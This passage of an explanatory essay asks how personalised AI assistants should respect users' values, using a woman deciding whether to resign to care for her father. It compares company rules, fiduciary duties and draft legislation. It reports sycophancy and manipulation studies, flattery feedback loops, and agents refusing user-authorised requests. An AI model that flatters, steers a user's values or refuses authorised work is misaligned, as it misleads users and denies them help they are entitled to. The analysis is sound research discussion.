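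Cheng and colleagues suspect a loop in which users who receive verdicts ask for more and rate the verdicts highly, and developers train on those ratings. They found some support in an earlier trial that randomly gave 1,015 people a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot for three weeks. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. So a model's behaviour affects how people use it, but flattery didn't increase these requests more than challenge did. If each verdict led to more requests, the gap with the balanced chatbot would probably have widened during the trial. It didn't, though three weeks may be too short to tell.

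None of this measures a change in anyone's values. The closest evidence Cheng and colleagues cite is about attitudes. In earlier experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The same could happen between Ana and her brother.

### Seeing your values described by an AI

An assistant can also change how people see themselves by telling them what they value. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend. Participants also answered Schwartz's 57 questions about values. An AI then predicted their answers from the chats, and participants read its reasons during interviews.

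The predictions matched people's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 64% of the time. Without knowing which chart was which, five of the 20 participants thought the AI's chart of their values described them better than the one based on their own answers. Thirteen left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6. The AI gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the AI's explanation, he decided it was right and he just didn't think about national security. But a month of small talk in which the subject never came up is poor evidence that he doesn't care about it, though he may have learned something about himself. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that several participants noticed themselves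 being swayed in this way as it happened.

Other people rejected the AI's account of their values or had good reasons to accept it. A man who had rated caring for nature 6 out of 6 rejected the AI's rating of 2. One woman preferred the AI's chart because she had misread some of the survey questions, and another because she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale. An outside description can therefore correct errors in how people see their own values, as well as introduce them.

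The participants came from the researchers' own networks, and nobody checked whether they still saw themselves differently a month later. But the AI tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Ana might believe such an error and conclude that her sense of duty was never really hers. If assistants made the same mistake about millions of users, and some of those users believed it, a tool for learning each person's values would push many of them in the same direction.

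### Friends, books and shared standards

Ana's parents, her friends and the novels she read at twenty all helped form her values, and nobody concludes from this that a company should rank her priorities for her.

Some influences are still worse than others. By Gerald Dworkin's test, one sign of a worse influence is that it stops working once the person discovers it. Ana could go on loving the piano after learning that a friend had encouraged her to take it up. But if she learned that her assistant had treated her brother as selfish for six months because of one angry message, she would probably want to think again about him.

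Friends also have advantages over an assistant as influences on Ana, because they disagree with one another, know her brother, and have lives of their own that limit how far they will adapt to her. But some friends flatter, and an assistant can be more patient and better informed than any of them. In the experiment on matching opinions, people changed their minds more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them. An assistant that adapts to Ana may therefore be more likely to harden her existing views than to change them. This would not replace her values with the company's, but it would still be a loss, because she would have fewer occasions to revise her views.

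An assistant that follows a shared standard also influences its users. If the standard always puts income first, the assistant pushes every user towards income, including those who started out like Ana. Cheng and colleagues worry that people who ask the same few systems similar questions will reach similar judgements. A standard assistant can also learn to seek users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a standard ChatGPT model, because it had made the model too flattering.

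Personalisation doesn't guarantee variety. Training an assistant to maximise satisfaction rewards it for moving each user towards whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy, and those may be much the same for everybody. The bias is also harder to find, because it is spread across private conversations, whereas outsiders can question a standard assistant, notice a slant and complain. A spot check of ordinary users would probably have missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced, since 98% of users never saw it. These problems are a good reason to have shared rules about how assistants adapt, but they don't justify giving everyone the same advice.

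### Showing the profile

If Ana can read what her assistant has inferred, she can delete the note about her brother. But a well-written profile can persuade people as well as inform them, as it did with the man who gave up his own answer about national security.

The assistant can reduce this risk by asking for her own view first and showing the evidence for each entry. She can more easily dispute "Resents her brother: one message on 4 March, after he missed a visit" than "values independence from family". If a subject has never come up, the profile should record that instead of giving it a low score.

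The assistant also doesn't need the profile for every question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving it out when a task requires factual correction or justified disagreement. Ana's resentment doesn't affect whether her brother is legally obliged to contribute to their father's care, so including it could only distort the answer.

### Asking instead of inferring

A direct question keeps the assistant from turning one bad evening into a lasting trait, and it suits the PRISM-X participants' dislike of inference.

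However, asking comes too late if the user has already changed. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will sincerely ask for more of them. Carroll and colleagues point out that regularly relearning someone's preferences doesn't solve this, because the person may confirm the new ones. The assistant therefore needs to ask about its influence before it has had much. It could ask Ana in March whether she wants it to take her side about her brother or to question her account. It could also keep her dated answers, so that in September she can compare them with her current views and decide which she stands by.

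The assistant can also ask questions instead of giving verdicts, but users may not reward it for this. Cheng and colleagues trained models to leave more of the judgement to the user, then had people compare the new answers with the original verdicts. People chose the new answers 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53.1% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The second figure is too close to half to rule out chance. A developer that trained on answers to the first question would slowly remove the behaviour that Ana might want if asked the second.

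### Not training on momentary approval

Developers could collect ratings weeks later, once users have seen how the advice turned out. This would catch a false claim that a ticket was booked, but not a change of taste, because users would rate the advice by their changed tastes. In the two-period example, scoring by Ana's final tastes favours verdicts by 13 to 10.

Safeguards during training are also only a partial remedy. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, although the models did better on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

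It is safer not to train the assistant on the reactions of the people it advises. It can still adapt to Ana by reading her instructions and notes in the prompt. Training then doesn't reward it for changing her values, although a profile in the prompt can still make it too agreeable. The company must also choose between versions of its model, and if it keeps whichever one people use most, the incentive to please them returns. Tolety and colleagues include A/B testing, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results, among the methods that lead to sycophancy.

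Researchers could test for the loop directly by using the mistakes in people's profiles. They would give one group an assistant that uses its profile of each person, and another group an assistant that compiles a profile but never uses it. Both groups would fill in a values questionnaire at the start and again after six months. If the first group's answers moved further towards the values wrongly recorded in their profiles than the second group's did, the assistant would be changing the values it was supposed to serve.

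## How much do AI companies' published rules let a user decide?

Dated notes, clarifying questions and the other safeguards against influence protect Ana only if the company behind her assistant adopts them. Several companies now publish the behaviour they want from their models, though Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers have little independent guidance on how to write such documents. OpenAI's Model Spec mainly ranks instructions and states rules, while Anthropic's constitution mainly describes the character and judgement the company wants its Claude models to have.

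### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and the current one on 29 October 2026. The spec centres on a chain of command, which gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The October 2025 version set out five levels (OpenAI, 2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared that version with the current one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged.

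| Level | What it contains | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, such as not helping to build a bomb | No |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group, such as users under 18 | No |
| Developer | Instructions from a business that builds a product on the model | No |
| User | The user's own instructions, and strong defaults such as objectivity | Yes, by saying so |
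| Guideline | Weak defaults, such as tone and format | Yes, even without saying so |

The top two levels are what OpenAI calls hard rules. They mostly forbid things, and Ana's question about resigning comes nowhere near them.

Guideline-level defaults can shift with context. The model may swear if a user asks it to talk like a realistic pirate, because the request implies swearing, and it may answer briefly if Ana always writes two-line messages. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". If the model merely guessed that Ana wanted a one-sided case for resigning, she might take it for a fair summary, whereas she would know it was one-sided if she had asked for it.

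The October revision drops most of the detailed style guidance so that style can follow people's preferences, but it keeps the stronger protection for objectivity. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI also cut principles such as "love humanity" and "be curious", which he doesn't consider matters of style. He has a point, since noticing that Ana is exhausted involves more than adopting a warm tone.

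A new section covers memories and past conversations. By Mowshowitz's summary, it tells the model to use what it knows about someone without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the current request or revealing private information. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes one of its cases, in which a user confides a pregnancy in one chat and later asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should not mention the pregnancy.

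These rules are clear about Ana's style and about facts, but less clear about her values. If she writes "assume that I will look after my father", that is an instruction, and the model should plan on that basis. If it has only inferred from old chats that she believes daughters have a duty to look after their parents, it may treat this as evidence of what she wants, but it shouldn't argue from that belief merely because she would like the argument. The sensible course is to ask her.

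Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also limit what the user decides. Suppose Ana's employer provides an assistant built on GPT and tells it not to discuss resignations. That instruction overrides her request for a resignation letter. OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects overly restrictive products to lose customers, but that does little to help an employee who didn't choose the product. Ana can still use ChatGPT at home, where OpenAI promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions and says that personalisation should not override anything above guideline level.

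### OpenAI's case against judging its users

OpenAI says its mission is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. The March article argues that if OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI prefers models that follow the chain of command even when some people dislike the result. For instance, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business.

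This argument resembles the one for neutrality, but it is about instructions. It explains why the model should do as Ana says once she has told it how to weigh her father's comfort against her income. Most people who ask whether to resign won't have given such an instruction, so OpenAI's defaults and training determine how the answer weighs the two. OpenAI therefore makes some moral judgements on its users' behalf, though it avoids others about them. The same article concedes that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" is "inherently value-laden", and that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make.

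The October version goes further on whether a model should serve what people would want on reflection. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement and risks paternalism. The model may consider how the user would respond to new information or more time, and may point out, for example, that someone could regret sending an angry email. But it may not act on its guess about what the user would decide as though the user had already decided it.

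That is close to Yudkowsky's rule for friends, and it suits Ana's midnight resignation. The model can remind her that she wrote three earlier letters and sent none, ask whether she wants to wait until morning, and write the letter if she says no. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wise to wait a night before sending an angry email, but Ana's decision is harder because she might reasonably approve of either choice later.

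### Five things Claude should attend to

Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude behaves. The constitution names five things for Claude to attend to when somebody asks for help. Suppose Ana asks for a resignation letter:

| Consideration | Meaning | For Ana's letter |
|---|---|---|
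| Immediate desires | The result she wants now, read neither too literally nor too liberally | A letter she can send, without an essay on caring |
| Final goals | The purpose behind the request | Looking after her father without losing her home |
| Background desiderata | Standards she hasn't stated but would expect | A courteous tone that protects her reference |
| Autonomy | Her right to decide matters within her own life | Whether to resign is up to her |
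| Wellbeing | Her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests | She sounds exhausted, so Claude considers whether to mention it |

"Desiderata" means things wanted. The first three considerations help Claude work out what Ana is asking for, and they allow it to mention the three-day week that her employer offers carers. On autonomy, Anthropic says Claude may voice concerns about a user's choice but should then respect it.

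Users can change some of Claude's defaults. They can ask for crude language or harsh feedback, and they can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, as long as nothing indicates that they are at risk. As with OpenAI, businesses that build on the model generally have more say than users. But businesses may not make Claude work against users, and Claude should tell users when it can't help with something, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. An employee with a restricted assistant therefore gets the notice that a company owes to people who rely on it.

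### Where care and respect pull apart

Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. An assistant can often do both. For example, telling Ana how resigning would affect her pension serves her interests and leaves the decision with her. The two aims conflict once she has heard the warning and no longer wants to discuss it.

Suppose Ana has talked to Claude about her father every night for a month and has stopped phoning her friends. She asks it not to suggest that she see anyone else. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to do as she asks, but concern for her wellbeing is a reason to mention her friends anyway. Under the constitution's passage on reliance, which is meant for cases like this, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The case is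 different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is bad for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

The test works well for the programmer, who would probably give the same answer if asked, but less well for Ana. Claude has to predict what she would think of her evenings on reflection, and its prediction may depend on its own idea of a good social life. Some of the people Cheng and colleagues studied wanted to rely on their assistant less once they saw how they used it, but others did not, and Claude can't tell which group Ana is in without asking her.

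Anthropic says that if somebody wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. It warns against flattery and encouraging isolation, but it also counts moralising and various forms of paternalism as disrespectful. This leaves much to the model's judgement in each conversation. A model with good judgement will treat Ana better than a fixed rule would, but she can't easily predict what it will do. OpenAI's October text is firmer on this point, because under it the model may raise the question but may not answer it for her. Claude could do the same by asking her once whether she is happy with how much she relies on it, and then dropping the subject.

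### Ana's question under both sets of rules

If Ana types only "Should I resign to care for my father?", the two assistants would probably give similar answers. Under either document, the assistant should give her accurate information about her options and leave the choice to her. Claude might be more likely to ask how she is coping, although OpenAI now lists care among the Spec's five core values. The other four are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and support for human agency.

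Claude and GPT could differ more if they remember Ana's old chats but she has given no instruction. If those chats make her sense of duty obvious, Claude's concern for her final goals gives it a reason to plan around that duty. GPT could use the same chats to understand her aims, but its rule on objectivity makes it riskier to base the whole answer on a point of view it has inferred, so it would have more reason to check with her first. Ana would have to send one more message, but checking would protect her if the assistant had mistaken affection for duty or treated what she said in one bad week as a conviction.

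The two companies' rules differ most clearly if Ana writes, "Tell me I'm doing the right thing, and don't mention the drawbacks." OpenAI lets an explicit instruction override objectivity, so GPT may argue only for resigning. Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty, which rules out even white lies. Claude could write the case for resigning as an exercise in arguing one side, and it could be kind in what it emphasises, but it shouldn't sincerely tell her that she is right if it thinks otherwise. OpenAI therefore lets the user decide more here, though Ana gains little, because reassurance she has dictated can't tell her much.

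These are predictions from the rules, and neither company promises that its models will always follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's answers may fall short of the constitution. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's March article gave several reasons for such gaps. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI published a set of test scenarios with the article and reported that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after them.

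### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It focuses mainly on keeping advanced AI under human control. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

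Human control in the sense of being able to stop or correct an assistant is different from a user's control over the advice she gets. A model could let people switch it off at any moment and still tell every user to put income before family. The person with the authority to stop or correct the assistant may also be the user's employer, so this kind of control doesn't always favour her. It does rule out some of the worst conduct towards her, because an assistant that stays within its instructions won't secretly hold back a letter it has agreed to send.

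### What people can change, and how many do

What users can decide depends on the product's settings as well as the company's rules for the model. ChatGPT lets users write standing instructions, read and edit its memory, and choose a preset personality. Claude also accepts standing instructions about how it should respond. The presets mostly change style. Standing instructions can do more, because users can state their values in their own words, including values that no menu would list.

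Most people may never change the defaults. In 2011, the design researcher Jared Spool wrote that he had collected people's settings files for Microsoft Word and found that fewer than 5% of those people had changed any setting. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, and users he interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a good reason. It was off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros. People can keep a default because they trust it, even when nobody chose it with them in mind.

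ChatGPT provides a closer comparison. Until August 2025, users who wanted a model that reasons at length before answering had to select one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that month that 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users had been using such a model on a given day. After OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to longer reasoning by itself, the figures rose to 24% and 7%. Part of the rise may reflect curiosity about a new model, and free users had limited access before. Still, far more people got the feature once they no longer had to choose it.

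Neither figure measures how many people tell an assistant about their values, and counts of changed settings miss many changes because people can also change a default by writing "shorter, please" in the chat. But people ask for a shorter answer because they can see that the one they got is too long. An answer that prioritises protecting a career without stating it looks like ordinary good advice, so Ana may not realise that there is anything to change.

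OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that no single set of behaviour is likely to suit everyone, and that "the defaults of a model are powerful". Both claims are plausible, and together they imply that a right to customise can achieve only a limited amount. If only one user in twenty states her values, the other nineteen get advice based on the company's ranking of values, even if the rules let them change it freely. A developer that wants users to decide therefore has to make the assistant ask them by default. For example, before comparing Ana's options, the assistant could ask whether she has already decided to care for her father herself or is still deciding.

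## Should an assistant serve the user's interests or the standards of its role instead?

Some critics would rather not base an assistant's behaviour on what its user says she values. They propose two alternatives that still focus on serving her. In one, the assistant follows the standards of its role, as a good secretary would. In the other, the company behind the assistant owes her a fiduciary duty to put her interests before its own.

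Serving someone's interests is different from serving her values or obeying her. Suppose Ana writes, "Draft my resignation letter, effective at the end of the month." The assistant knows that she most wants to keep her father at home for as long as he lives and her savings would last eighteen months without a salary.

| What the assistant serves | What it does |
|---|---|
| Her instruction | Drafts the letter |
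| Her values | Warns her that she may have to move her father when the money runs out, and suggests the three-day week that her employer offers carers |
| Her interests, as a cautious financial planner might see them | Advises her to keep her full-time job and pension and pay for professional care |

In the second response, the assistant questions only how she pursues her aim, and it can still write the letter if she wants it. In the third, it replaces her aim, because it treats the years with her father as a loss to avoid.

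### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the case for role standards in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent people's values and tries to satisfy them as fully as possible. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) in Munich writes that most widely used systems still rely on this assumption, whether or not their developers state it.

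As Edelman and colleagues also point out, a ranking of options doesn't show the reasons behind it, and these matter when a new option appears. Suppose Ana prefers unpaid leave to resigning, and her employer then offers her a better-paid post in another city. She may want the post if she preferred leave because it protects her income, but probably won't if she preferred it because she hopes to return to colleagues she likes. An assistant can't predict her choice from the ranking alone. Values such as honesty or health carry more information, because the words for them describe something as well as praising it.

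Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest thinking of a decision as three stages. People judge the options by each of their values, weigh those judgements against each other as far as they can, and then choose. The weighing sometimes fails, as in their example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may be unable to rank the two options and yet not be indifferent between them, since adding a small sum of money to one wouldn't decide the choice. A single score for each option can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

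Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, doesn't help with the reasons either. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of an option = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability × utility)

If a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, she chooses as though she were maximising expected utility. One condition is that she doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But a man whose greatest wish is to humiliate his brother can meet every condition. He can use expected utility theory to find the plan most likely to work, and the theory contains no objection to his wish. So a proof that an assistant maximises its user's expected utility would not show that it behaves acceptably.

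These are good arguments against aligning an assistant with the user's preferences. They are much weaker against aligning it with the user's values, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences leave values out. But the researchers go further and argue that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant.

### The norms of a good assistant

Ordinary training already works partly this way. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and a rater can judge that without wanting either answer, just as a vegetarian chef can judge which steak is better cooked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that such training teaches models a standard for answers, even though developers describe it as learning human preferences.

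They sketch a standard for assistants that has four parts. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person values, or that what she wants in one setting holds in another. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It understands and respects her values and leaves room for them to change. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

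Respect for the user's values is therefore one of the norms, and the two views mostly lead to the same conclusions about decisions within a user's own life. The assistant still has to learn what each person wants, but it learns separately how a good assistant should use that knowledge. Under this standard, Ana's assistant should plan around her father.

The two views differ over what gives the norm its authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate standards for it that nobody could reasonably reject. Employers and pension providers have a stake in whether people leave work. If they persuaded the other parties that assistants should discourage resignations, Ana would have to show that she could reasonably reject the rule. Under the argument from self-determination, she wouldn't have to show this, because the decision is hers regardless of what others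 negotiate.

The negotiations might also fail, in which case Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on. Somebody would have to work these out on their behalf, as with idealised preferences. They add that disagreement matters little where a system barely affects outsiders, because each party can then use a system aligned with its own goals. This applies to most of Ana's questions about her own career, but common norms are a better guide for her messages to her father about selling his house, because those affect him.

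Two parts of the sketch need to be more precise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, and *Positive Alignment* likewise allows role standards to override preferences in some circumstances. If the assistant has only inferred Ana's values, giving them priority would let it refuse to help with her letter based on a guess. The norm about hard choices could also make the assistant too reluctant to give advice. If Ana has said that her father comes first and asks what to do, an assistant that declines to recommend anything is ignoring what she said.

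A role with a narrow purpose can justify more resistance to a user's requests. A chess tutor who won't reveal the best move is helping the pupil learn, which is what the pupil came for. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable purpose, so its role gives it little reason to resist a user who hasn't asked it to.

### A company that owes loyalty

Norms for an assistant don't by themselves restrain the company that controls it. One objection to Lang's adviser, which reasons with users about who they want to become, is that someone could use such advisers to manipulate people where power is unequal. Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that the design, if followed, should rule out interference by third parties. A fiduciary duty is one way to make a company follow it.

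Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that many developers already have a moral fiduciary duty to their users. Developers control an assistant's training, memory and character, and users come to rely on them over months of use without being able to check how they use that control. For Lange, the duty also requires an undertaking to act for the other person, since an employer has power over an employee's interests without being her fiduciary. A company can give this undertaking by building a product that presents itself as attentive to the user's interests and invites her to depend on it. A general-purpose assistant qualifies if someone has used it for months, given it standing instructions and trusted it with personal information.

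Four duties follow:

| Duty | What the company must do | How it could fail Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Keep its commercial interests from overriding the user's | It trains the assistant to prolong her nightly chats because heavy users renew their subscriptions |
| Care | Make competent decisions, and look for harms that users can't see for themselves | It never checks whether months of such chats leave people more isolated |
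| Good faith | Use its power to change the assistant only for purposes consistent with what users signed up for | It overrides her standing instructions because it believes people should hear more objections |
| Candour | Tell users what they need to know to protect themselves | It changes the assistant's memory without notice |

A company can breach loyalty without hurting anyone. Lange compares such a company to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she profits. She has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of conflicts of interest. The company should remove such a conflict if it can, and otherwise keep it away from decisions that affect users, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design training. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity. This could be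 demanding, because a model can be trained directly to increase a measure of engagement, whereas a financial adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice.

Stanford HAI proposes a narrower legal duty for any company that develops or deploys an agent. The company would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, keep it from steering users towards the company's products against their interests, and get informed consent before using the agent's data for anything beyond the task. Some high-stakes actions would also need the user's consent. The brief argues that disclosure alone is too weak because people seldom see the options an agent passed over. The duty would apply only while an agent acts with authority the user has delegated. It would cover an agent that books a care home for Ana's father, but probably not a conversation about whether she should resign.

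Commentators disagree about whether any of this needs a new law. Stanford HAI thinks it does, because traditional agency law requires the client to have direct control over the agent's actions. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that courts can start now by examining how a company markets and designs its system and how people rely on it.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would write similar duties into American law. Warner released a draft on 29 June and introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it is before the Senate's commerce committee. In the draft, online platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to admit registered agents on the same terms as the users they represent, which is what Amazon has resisted in its dispute with Perplexity. In return, an agent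 could not manage a user's affairs online in any way that:

- benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user";
- will result in "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user";
- is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user".

The last two rules can conflict. Suppose Ana clearly tells an agent to cash in part of her retirement savings to pay for her father's care, and she will owe an early withdrawal penalty. An agent that makes the withdrawal risks breaking the rule on harm. One that openly declines may break neither rule, since both concern how it manages her accounts, though she could argue that it had failed in the draft's separate duty of care. A cautious company would therefore have it decline.

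Ana's consent to the penalty wouldn't solve this, because the draft forbids waiving the duties through "any form of user consent". That clause sensibly prevents companies from hiding a waiver in their terms of service. But the draft doesn't define harm, and the law would encourage paternalism, despite being meant to secure loyalty, unless regulators exclude losses that a user knowingly accepts.

### What companies promise now

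*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a study for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None accepted a duty of loyalty. All four placed the risk of relying on answers largely on the user, through accuracy warnings, disclaimers about professional advice and limits on liability. Paying for a better plan generally didn't change this. So although Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe considerable concern for users, Ana would struggle to enforce it as a contractual promise.

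Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent within a limited role, because lawyers might otherwise lose the legal protection for what clients tell them. Greenwood infers that companies choose to offer consumers weaker terms, and proposes that sellers of AI agents accept specific duties by contract. The user would add a file of spending limits, approved suppliers and preferences. This would at least give Ana's own priorities some contractual force.

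### Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers

Professionals have long had to combine loyalty with their own expertise, and they take the client's aims as given to different degrees.

Lawyers go furthest in deferring to their clients. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of a case, including whether to settle, and to consult the client about the means. The lawyer may raise moral or social considerations but can't settle a case against the client's wishes because she thinks the client is vindictive.

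A doctor's profession gives her an aim, the patient's health. Patients may refuse treatment, but they can't make a doctor provide treatment she considers inappropriate. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court limited doctors' discretion over what to tell patients. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9% to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, partly because she expected women who knew of the risk to ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that the doctor should have told Montgomery and let her choose. An assistant makes the same mistake if it hides a carer's benefit from Ana because knowing about the benefit might tempt her to resign.

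Financial advisers fall in between. They ask about the client's goals and tolerance for risk, and then take responsibility for whether their advice suits her. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission explained that clients can't waive an investment adviser's fiduciary duty but can agree with the adviser on its scope. A similar rule would improve Warner's draft, because Ana could authorise the withdrawal without releasing the company from its duty of loyalty.

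The lawyer is the best model for her decision about resigning, because she sets the objective and needs help with the means. If she asks how much of her father's medicine is safe, the assistant should behave more like a doctor. But it has no doctor's licence and can't examine him, and as Marks points out, users may reasonably expect different things from a "doctor bot" and a doctor. The shared standards of all three professions also require members to find out what each client wants, so such standards don't have to rank every client's aims the same way.

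### Who decides what is in her best interests?

Much of the duty of loyalty requires no theory of what is good for Ana. If a care home pays the company for referrals, that payment gives her no reason to choose the home, whatever she values. A rule against letting the payment influence the recommendation can protect her without specifying her aims.

To meet its duty of care, a company needs some idea of what counts as harm. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone deciding in the best interests of a person who can't decide for himself to consider his wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. If Ana's father lost the capacity to decide where to live, his values would still count. It would be strange for a company to give less weight to the values of a competent adult. On this view, serving Ana's interests means starting from her values and correcting mistakes about the facts.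 The planner's advice to keep her job then no longer looks obviously right.

Fiduciary duty still adds a requirement of loyalty to personal alignment. An assistant that had adapted perfectly to Ana's values would be disloyal if it found three care homes that suited them equally well and always recommended the one that paid for the recommendation.

Lange offers good faith as protection against paternalism. Suppose a developer makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is better for users. The developer has no commercial conflict, since it expects to lose business, and it announces the change with its reasons. Lange still counts the change as a breach of good faith if users didn't authorise it, even if the developer is right about their welfare. Users don't accept the developer's idea of a good life by signing up for its assistant.

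This protection begins only when someone starts using the product. Lange gives developers wide latitude over the original design, so a company would not breach good faith by launching an assistant that always puts careers first. Ana could object if her existing assistant changed in that way, but a new customer criticising the original design would need the argument from self-determination or from fair dealing.

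The duty of care could also bring paternalism back. To find harms that build up over months, a company has to watch its users more closely, and Lange acknowledges that this gives it more power over them. The company also has to judge whether a habit such as Ana's nightly conversations is harmful, as Claude does under Anthropic's rule on reliance, and faces the same difficulty. Lange suggests independent review of such judgements. Reviewers could detect a commercial motive, but they couldn't tell what Ana would endorse without asking her.

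### Can a duty on the company govern the model?

Stanford HAI notes that software has no assets to pay damages, so a legal duty of loyalty has to fall on companies, as W3C's duties do. But nobody at a company reads most answers before users do, and its staff may not know why the model gave a particular one.

Lange argues that a developer's duty of loyalty covers the conditions under which it makes decisions, so correcting the model's behaviour isn't enough to fulfil it. A company could train a model to flatter users less and still have good reason to let the flattery return. A company with no conflict of interest is less likely to produce a model that gives bad advice, but it still has to test the advice because it might accidentally train the model to steer people.

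Warner's draft combines the two approaches. It states the duties as rules for the agent's conduct, but requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance and holds the provider responsible for "a pattern or practice of violations". Regulators would therefore need a way to detect such patterns.

Researchers have begun to turn the duties into tests. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) checks the records of agents that bargain for a user. It counts an agent as disloyal if it commits the user to terms worse than her current limit, and as breaching confidentiality if it reveals that limit. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, a contract that set out its duties. A model acting as judge passed it in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It typically failed by refusing a request that the user had authorised. Only three of the 47 scenarios tested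 whether payments from a seller changed its choice, so the study is weak evidence of how well the model resists conflicts of interest. The refusals are still a concern, because a company that fears liability may train its model to do less for users.

Advice is harder to test than bargaining, because Ana can't put a number on her father's comfort the way a seller can state a lowest acceptable price. An auditor could still test for disloyalty by asking an assistant to recommend a care home many times, with a referral fee attached to one home in half of the trials. If the assistant recommended that home more often in the trials with the fee, the company would have failed the test, and the auditor wouldn't need to know which home was best. But to judge whether the recommended home suited Ana's father, the auditor would have to know what he and Ana wanted from it.
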